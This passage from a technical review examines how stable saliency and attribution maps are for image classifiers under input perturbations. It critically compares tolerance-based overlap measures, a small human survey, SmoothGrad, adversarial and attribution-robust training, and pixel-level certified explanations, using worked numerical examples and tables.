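Both kinds of training make the maps much harder to disturb. The effect is clear in plain overlap and tolerance but barely visible in the combined measure. Across the three kinds of training and the three kinds of change to the image, plain overlap on flowers ranges from 0.18 to 0.90, while the combined measure stays between 0.94 and 0.98. The combined measure is therefore of little use for comparing the networks, since it is nearly the same whether their maps change a lot or a little.

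Kamath and colleagues state in their abstract that the advantage of adversarial training disappears on larger datasets. Their evidence comes from ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, which they tested with random noise but not with the deliberate attacks. The adversarially trained network had the lower plain overlap for four of six attribution methods. With Integrated Gradients, for example, its overlap was 0.19, compared with 0.26 for the normal network. With DeepLIFT, its overlap was higher, at 0.56 compared with 0.29.

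With a tolerance of three pixels, the adversarially trained network scores higher for four of the six methods, including Integrated Gradients (0.73 compared with 0.71). The claim therefore depends on the plain overlap measure that the rest of the paper criticises. The paper also includes no deliberate attacks on ImageNet, which would matter most because adversarial training helped most against such attacks on the flower images.

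Kamath and colleagues also cite a finding that is hard to reconcile with their account of concentration. Chalasani and colleagues found that adversarial training makes Integrated Gradients maps sparser, as measured by the Gini index. So the networks that put attribution on fewer pixels also had more stable maps. Sparser maps may still cover several parts, and adversarial training changes much else about a network. But if concentration itself made maps brittle, one would not expect the sparser maps to be more stable.

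### Asking people whether the maps differ

Kamath and colleagues checked whether tolerance matches what people see by showing participants a flower picture with two Integrated Gradients maps, for example one from the original picture and one from an altered copy. The participants did not know which was which. They could answer that both maps explain the image well and are similar, that both explain it well but differ, that only map A explains it well and B is different, that only map B does and A is different, or that neither does.

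Suppose A is the original map and B the altered one. The researchers counted the answer "only A explains the image well, B is different" as agreement with plain overlap, and every other answer except "neither" as agreement with window tolerance. Only one of the three answers counted in favour of tolerance says that the maps are similar. The other two are "both explain the image well, but are dissimilar" and the answer that prefers the altered map and calls the original different.

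The paper reports results for three questions. The tolerance column shows the share of old top pixels that have a new top pixel within three pixels.

| Change to the image | Plain overlap | With tolerance | Counted as agreeing with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k attack | 0.34 | 0.93 | 70.37% |
| Top-k attack | 0.08 | 0.52 | 81.48% |
| Random noise | 0.36 | 0.80 | 93.55% |

The paper doesn't state how many people answered, but the rounded percentages suggest a small survey. The smallest samples that fit are 19 of 27, 22 of 27 and 29 of 31, though multiples of those numbers would fit too.

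People who picked one of the four counted answers at random would agree with tolerance 75% of the time. With 27 answers, a typical deviation from that figure is about eight percentage points, so neither result for the top-k attack is distinguishable from guessing. Oddly, agreement was also higher for maps scored as half changed under tolerance than for those scored as nearly unchanged.

The 94% for random noise is unlikely to come from guessing, and it fits the evidence that noise mostly causes small shifts. But even for this result, the published figures don't separate people who found the maps similar from people who found them different but equally good. In another question, with a picture of a lily of the valley, more than half of those counted as agreeing preferred the attacked map to the original. Their preference may reflect the quality of the original map, but it is hardly evidence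 that they found the two maps similar. Counting "similar" against the three "different" answers would have tested the measure more directly.

### Later use

A limited search found no direct reply to the spreading proposal and no later work that adopts it. Researchers have mostly kept the older measures. For example, *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) compares maps by plain top-k overlap, Kendall's rank correlation and cosine similarity. Kiourti and colleagues cite an earlier version of the work by Kamath and colleagues when they note that existing measures react to random changes in the input, but they changed which images to compare rather than adding a tolerance.

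Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, briefly cite Kamath and colleagues as an example of relying on several correlated measures, which they say can be misleading. A network's maps can be perfectly stable because it no longer classifies anything correctly, and no variant of top-k overlap would reveal that. They therefore report accuracy, training time and design constraints alongside stability.

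Their own measure of stability is the largest value of $2\sin(\alpha/2)$ that an attack can reach, leaving aside a penalty for changes in the network's output. Here $\alpha$ is the angle between the two maps, treated as long lists of scores. In the row of 100 pixels, moving the attribution from the even to the odd columns of the head makes the two maps perpendicular, which gives a value of 1.41. Moving it all to the wing gives the same value. This measure, from 2026, therefore still has the problem that window tolerance addresses.

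## Smoothing, robust training and certificates

Choosing spread-out pixels changes neither the classifier nor the scores in the map. Other remedies for brittleness change the scores by averaging several maps or training the network differently. They also test the claim by Kamath and colleagues that concentration makes maps brittle. If it does, remedies that spread a map out should make it more stable, and those that concentrate it should make it less stable.

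### Averaging maps over noisy copies

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, add random noise to a photograph, compute the gradient map of each noisy copy and average the maps:

$$\hat M(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} M(x + \epsilon_j), \qquad \epsilon_j \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

They got good results when the noise had a standard deviation of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. They were motivated by an experiment in which they gradually altered a photograph, by too little in total for a person to see. The network classified every version correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel varied widely across the versions.

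In the head-and-wing example, suppose that the noise adds independent Gaussian errors with standard deviation $s$ to the two part scores. Under $\max(h, w)$, the gradient goes to whichever part has the higher noisy score. The difference between the noisy scores has mean $h - w$ and standard deviation $s\sqrt 2$, so the head's share of the averaged gradient is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{h - w}{s\sqrt 2}\right)$$

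where $\Phi$ is the normal cumulative distribution. The table uses $s = 0.1$ and the same small change to the image as before.

| Class score | Averaged gradient at (1.0, 0.9) | Averaged gradient at (0.94, 0.96) |
|---|---|---|
| $h + w$ | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| $\max(h, w)$ | (0.76, 0.24) | (0.44, 0.56) |
| $\min(h, w)$ | (0.24, 0.76) | (0.56, 0.44) |
| $\min(1, h + w)$ | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| $h$ | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

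With max, the head's share of the averaged gradient falls from 0.76 to 0.44, while its share of the plain gradient falls from 1 to 0. Averaging both spreads and stabilises the map, as the claim predicts. Unlike the plain gradient, it also distinguishes a wing that nearly ties with the head from one that the model ignores. Averaging doesn't help with the capped sum, because noise of this size almost never brings the total below 1.

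But if the noise stays fixed and the head's lead over the wing varies, more concentrated maps are more stable. When the wing starts at 0.5 instead of 0.9, the map is much more concentrated and much more stable. The head's share is 99.98%, and the same change lowers it only to 99.6%.

Averaging makes the map describe a different classifier. Wang and colleagues, citing a 2020 paper by Wang and co-authors, note that SmoothGrad gives the gradient of a smoothed model, whose score is the average over noisy copies of the input. Under max, this average is 1.02 at $(1.0, 0.9)$, while the real score is 1.0. Weakening the wing slightly would lower the smoothed score but leave the real one unchanged. The averaged map is therefore a poor guide to how the real classifier responds to a tiny change, though it may better show which parts could take over.

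The example also makes SmoothGrad look more effective than it would be on a photograph, because the noise is added directly to the part scores. In practice the noise is added to pixels, and most of it cancels when a part score sums many of them. Suppose that each part score depends equally on 600 colour values and moves by 0.0075 if all of them shift one level in the most effective direction, the rate assumed earlier. An attack of 8 levels moves the score by 0.06, while random noise of 38 levels, or 15% of the range, typically moves it by 0.012. With $s = 0.012$, the head's share under max falls from nearly 100% to about 12%, so the jump is almost as bad as without smoothing. To reach $s = 0.1$, a score would have to depend on only about eight colour values.

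A general bound leads to the same conclusion. If the gradient of the original score is never longer than $L$, the averaged gradient satisfies

$$\|\hat M(x + \delta) - \hat M(x)\| \le \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{L\,\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}$$

Smoothing the score limits its Hessian even for a ReLU network, where the bound of Dombrowski and colleagues is infinite. However, two gradients of length $L$ can never differ by more than $2L$, so with $\sigma = 0.15$ on a scale from 0 to 1, the smoothing bound is useful only for changes shorter than about 0.38. Shifting every colour value of a 224 by 224 photograph by 8 levels is a change of length 12.

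Measurements on real networks don't show SmoothGrad spreading attribution from one part to another. Wang and colleagues compared methods on 1,500 photographs with a box drawn around the object. With a standard ResNet-50, 47% of the plain gradient's attribution fell inside the box, compared with 55% for SmoothGrad, and their concentration measure rose from 3.92 to 4.06. This is probably because background gradients often change sign between noisy copies of the image and cancel when averaged, while those on the object persist. Smilkov and colleagues judged their maps by eye and did not measure stability, and neither study shows whether the more concentrated maps were also harder to attack.

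Noise can also push pixels outside the valid range. A black pixel falls below zero in half of the noisy copies, and the network was not trained on such values. *AdaptGrad* (2024) traces much of the speckle that remains in SmoothGrad maps to these samples. It reports a proportion of this "inherent noise" as high as 12.6%, and proposes choosing the noise to fit the valid range.

### Training the network against attacks

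Adversarial training changes the network instead of the map. For each training image, a search finds the small change that raises the loss most, and the network then learns from the altered image:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb E\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal L(x + \delta,\, y;\, \theta)\Big]$$

Adversarial training is meant to make predictions hard to disturb, but it also affects which evidence the network uses. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues analysed single-layer networks in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018; Kamath and colleagues cite the 2020 version). In these networks, the worst perturbation shifts each input by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction its weight makes harmful. An input whose average link to the class is weaker than $\epsilon$ therefore hurts the prediction more than it helps, and training pushes its weight towards zero.

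In the earlier goldfinch example, the head had a part score of 1 and the wing 0.3, and the wing contributed 8% of the class score after normal training. If an attacker can lower each part score by 0.4, the head's score falls to 0.6 and the wing's to −0.1, so adversarial training gives the wing no weight. A wing with a score of 0.9 would keep 0.5 under the same attack and contribute 43% of the class score, compared with 45% after normal training. In this model, adversarial training removes weak evidence but keeps a second strong part.

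Chalasani and colleagues found that the maps of deep networks also became sparser. The Gini index of Integrated Gradients rose by 0.06 on handwritten digits, 0.06 on pictures of clothing and 0.08 on CIFAR-10, while accuracy fell by 0.8, 4.7 and 0.6 percentage points. A standard penalty on weight size raised the index by only 0.004, 0.008 and 0.022, so not every restraint on the weights makes maps this much sparser.

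For stability they offer a theorem about single-layer networks, not a measurement on deep ones. Let $IG^{\mathcal L}(x, x')$ be the map that divides the change in the loss between $x$ and $x'$ among the pixels. Then, for common loss functions,

$$\mathcal L(x, y) + \max_{\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \|IG^{\mathcal L}(x, x')\|_1 \;=\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal L(x + \delta, y)$$

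Normal training with a penalty on unstable attributions is equivalent to adversarial training because the worst attack makes every pixel raise the loss. All the attributions then have the same sign, and by completeness their sizes add up to the rise in the loss.

The theorem has little bearing on whether attribution mass moves from a head to a wing, because it covers single-layer networks. Like the one-unit classifier described earlier, these have gradient maps that cannot change shape. For deep networks, the evidence that sparser maps are also more stable combines the Gini results with overlaps that Kamath and colleagues measured on other networks. This evidence counts against their claim less strongly than it would if both measurements came from the same network.

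In localisation tests, Wang and colleagues also found more concentrated attribution in an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than in the standard one. The share of attribution inside the object's box rose from 47% to 60% for the plain gradient and from 50% to 65% for Integrated Gradients. Their concentration measure rose from 3.92 to 4.10 and from 3.97 to 4.37, respectively. More attribution on the bird and less on the branch is an improvement for most viewers, but a box around the whole bird can't show whether the head gained attribution at the expense of the wing.

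Their explanation is that a robust network has smoother boundaries between classes, so the gradient at an image is closer to perpendicular to the nearest boundary. The distance between the gradient map at the image and the one at that boundary fell from 8.48 to 0.41. These maps were not rescaled to length 1, since the distance between them could then be at most 2, so some of the fall may reflect smaller gradients in the robust network.

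### Sparsity and stability on the same networks

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, measured both properties on the same networks. They also tested smoothing inside the network. After the first block of layers, they blur each feature map with a Gaussian filter, combine the blurred maps using learned weights and add the result to the originals. The blur is meant to suppress abrupt local changes in the features, which would otherwise make the gradient fluctuate.

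To test stability, they added random noise that left the prediction unchanged and compared the maps by structural similarity, which is 1 for identical pictures. On all three datasets, adversarial training made the maps more similar, and blurring increased the similarity further. They also measured Relative Output Stability (ROS), where lower is better. The table gives values for normal training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with the blur.

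| Images | Map | Gini: normal | Adversarial | With blur | ROS: normal | Adversarial | With blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Gradient | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| Clothing | Integrated Gradients | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 7.26 | 9.19 | 8.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gradient | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| CIFAR-10 | Integrated Gradients | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 4.25 | 4.48 | 4.36 |
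| ImageNette | Gradient | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| ImageNette | Integrated Gradients | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 5.56 | 5.60 | 5.57 |

ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet. In every row, adversarial training makes the maps sparser and less stable as measured by ROS, although the same maps are more stable by the other measure.

Bhusal and colleagues interpret the rise in ROS as a real drawback of adversarial training, but the way ROS is defined may explain part of it. ROS is usually defined as the relative change in the map divided by the change in the network's raw scores. Suppose robust training cuts the change in the map from 0.4 to 0.3 and the change in the scores from 0.2 to 0.1. The map is more stable, but ROS rises from 2 to 3. Sparse maps also have many values near zero, where a small absolute change is a large relative one.

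The pattern also fails with a median filter, where the sparser maps were the more stable ones in two comparisons. When Bhusal and colleagues used this filter instead of the Gaussian blur, the gradient maps on ImageNette were sparser than after adversarial training alone (Gini index 0.58 compared with 0.53) and more stable (ROS 2.55 compared with 2.88, where lower is better). With Integrated Gradients on clothing images, the median filter made the maps slightly less sparse (0.81 compared with 0.83) and less stable (11.94 compared with 9.19).

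These gains came with a large drop in accuracy on the larger photographs. Accuracy on ImageNette was 96.3% after normal training, 70.8% after adversarial training and 66.6% with the blur. The new maps also do not explain the original network's decisions, as was true of the maps from networks retrained on partly hidden objects.

Bhusal and colleagues also showed gradient maps to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. On a scale from 1 to 5, the students rated the maps' sufficiency as explanations at 2.08 for normal training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with the blur. Some described the adversarially trained network's maps as "sharper but incomplete" and missing structure around the object. That sounds like the head-only map, but the students could not know whether the network used the missing structure.

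### Training for a stable map

In *Robust Attribution Regularization*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019) train deep networks to keep Integrated Gradients stable by penalising the change in attribution between an image and a nearby altered copy, as in the theorem above. For single-layer networks, their objectives reduce to a standard form of training, but in deep networks they can give different results from adversarial training.

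Sarkar, Sarkar and Balasubramanian (2021), in *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness*, deliberately reward concentration. They observed that maps were less robust when attribution for the true class was spread evenly over the image. One of their two penalties therefore pushes the true class's map away from an even spread and pushes the map for the closest rival class towards an even spread. The other penalises changes in attribution, especially on pixels that already score highly. If concentration caused brittleness, the first penalty should make the maps less robust.

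The table gives the median top-k overlap after an attack, in per cent.

| Training | Flowers | Clothing | Digits | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 8.1 | 39.0 | 46.6 | 54.2 |
| Adversarial | 55.9 | 46.1 | 62.6 | 68.9 |
| Chen and colleagues | 66.3 | 72.1 | 72.5 | 74.0 |
| Sarkar and colleagues, without the concentration penalty | 68.4 | 79.1 | 77.9 | not reported |
| Sarkar and colleagues, both penalties | 69.5 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 77.2 |

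Adding the concentration penalty raised the overlap by 1.1 to 3.1 points. This is the closest thing to a direct test of the claim, and the result counts against it. But the gain is small, and the accuracies reported on flowers are consistent with a test set of only 136 pictures. Sarkar and colleagues also don't report how concentrated the maps became.

The attribution maps may not have become much more concentrated. The penalty first applies a softmax to the scores of all the pixels. Integrated Gradients of a class probability add up to at most 1, so in a flower picture of 16,384 pixels, 1,000 pixels might score 0.001 each and the rest 0. After the softmax, the weights of the important pixels are only 0.1% larger than the others, so the penalty is nearly the same for this fully concentrated map as for an even one. Individual scores could be larger if positive and negative ones cancel, but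 the formula as printed probably has little effect. Most of the improvement over adversarial training may come from training on images chosen to disturb the attributions, which both versions do.

A stable map can also keep the original map's omissions. Sarkar and colleagues compared their maps with those from the normally trained network and found a rank correlation of 0.90 on flowers, against 0.72 for adversarial training. They consider this a sign of quality because the training has not distorted the explanation. But if the original map left out a petal that mattered, a map that ranks the pixels in almost the same order probably leaves it out too.

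Later work focused on the order of the scores rather than their values. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, describe a 2022 method by Chen, Guo and co-authors that bounds the stability, or "thickness", of the top-k ranking. The order matters because top-k overlap changes only when a pixel outside the selection overtakes one inside it. In the earlier row of pixels, training that lowered the wing's columns from 0.98 to 0.80 would widen the gap between head and wing, so the slight change that made them swap ranks would no longer affect the overlap. The wing would also be even further from the top ten.

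### Guarantees for single pixels

All these methods are tested against particular attacks, and a better one might succeed where those failed. A certificate is a guarantee that covers every change up to a given size. Earlier certificates gave one number for the whole map, such as a minimum top-k overlap. Anani and colleagues certify each pixel separately, and their procedure works with any attribution method.

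They first reduce the map to two labels, "important" for the top $K$ per cent of pixels and "unimportant" for the rest. They then add noise to the image many times, recompute the labels and count the votes for each pixel. If one label wins more than a share $\tau$ of the votes, the pixel gets that label. Otherwise the procedure abstains. The guarantee holds for every change shorter than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

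With $\sigma = 0.15$ and $\tau = 0.75$, this gives $R = 0.10$. A small change to an image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds overlap heavily. A label with at least 75% of the votes at the original image can fall to 50% at a distance of $R$, but no lower, so the other label cannot win a majority. Because 100 noisy copies give only an estimate of the true share, a label needs nearly 90 of the 100 votes at a pixel for 99.9% confidence that its true share is at least 75%, before any correction for testing many pixels.

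The certified radius is small compared with the attacks of Ghorbani and colleagues, so a certified map can still change completely under them. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a change of length 0.10 spread evenly over a 224 by 224 photograph moves each value by less than a tenth of one level out of 255. The full 8-level attack is about 120 times as long.

Anani and colleagues tested 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet networks. In input-pixel maps, the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients had almost no certified pixels on ResNet-18. The best results came from RISE, which uses random masks, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back through the network by fixed rules. Maps of the last layer had many more certified pixels, which fits the idea that coarse features are less sensitive to noise.

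A map with more certified pixels is not always better. At the last layer of ResNet-18, the plain gradient had one of the highest certification rates because it produced nearly the same grid pattern for every image. When Anani and colleagues arranged four photographs in a grid, these certified maps located the right photograph no better than chance. The rate also depends on $K$. If $K$ is 5%, each pixel in a map of pure noise is unimportant in 95% of the copies, so with enough copies every pixel would be certified as unimportant.

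A guaranteed map can also omit a part that would have been enough for the prediction. Suppose the model computes $\max(h, w)$, the head and the wing each cover $K$ per cent of the picture, and the noise on the part scores is again 0.1. At $(1.0, 0.9)$, the head has the higher score in 76% of the copies, just above the threshold, so the procedure certifies the head as important and the wing as unimportant. The guarantee covers changes to the part scores of length up to 0.067. A change to $(0.94, 0.96)$ has length 0.085, so it falls outside the guarantee, and after it neither part has enough votes for a label.

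Comparing several values of $K$ can reveal parts that a single cut-off hides. On a photograph of a fish, the certified LRP map marks the eye when $K$ is 5% and the whole fish when $K$ is 50%. As with spread-out pixels, this works only if the map gives the other parts some attribution. A wing that loses to the head in every noisy copy gets no attribution, so changing $K$ won't reveal it.
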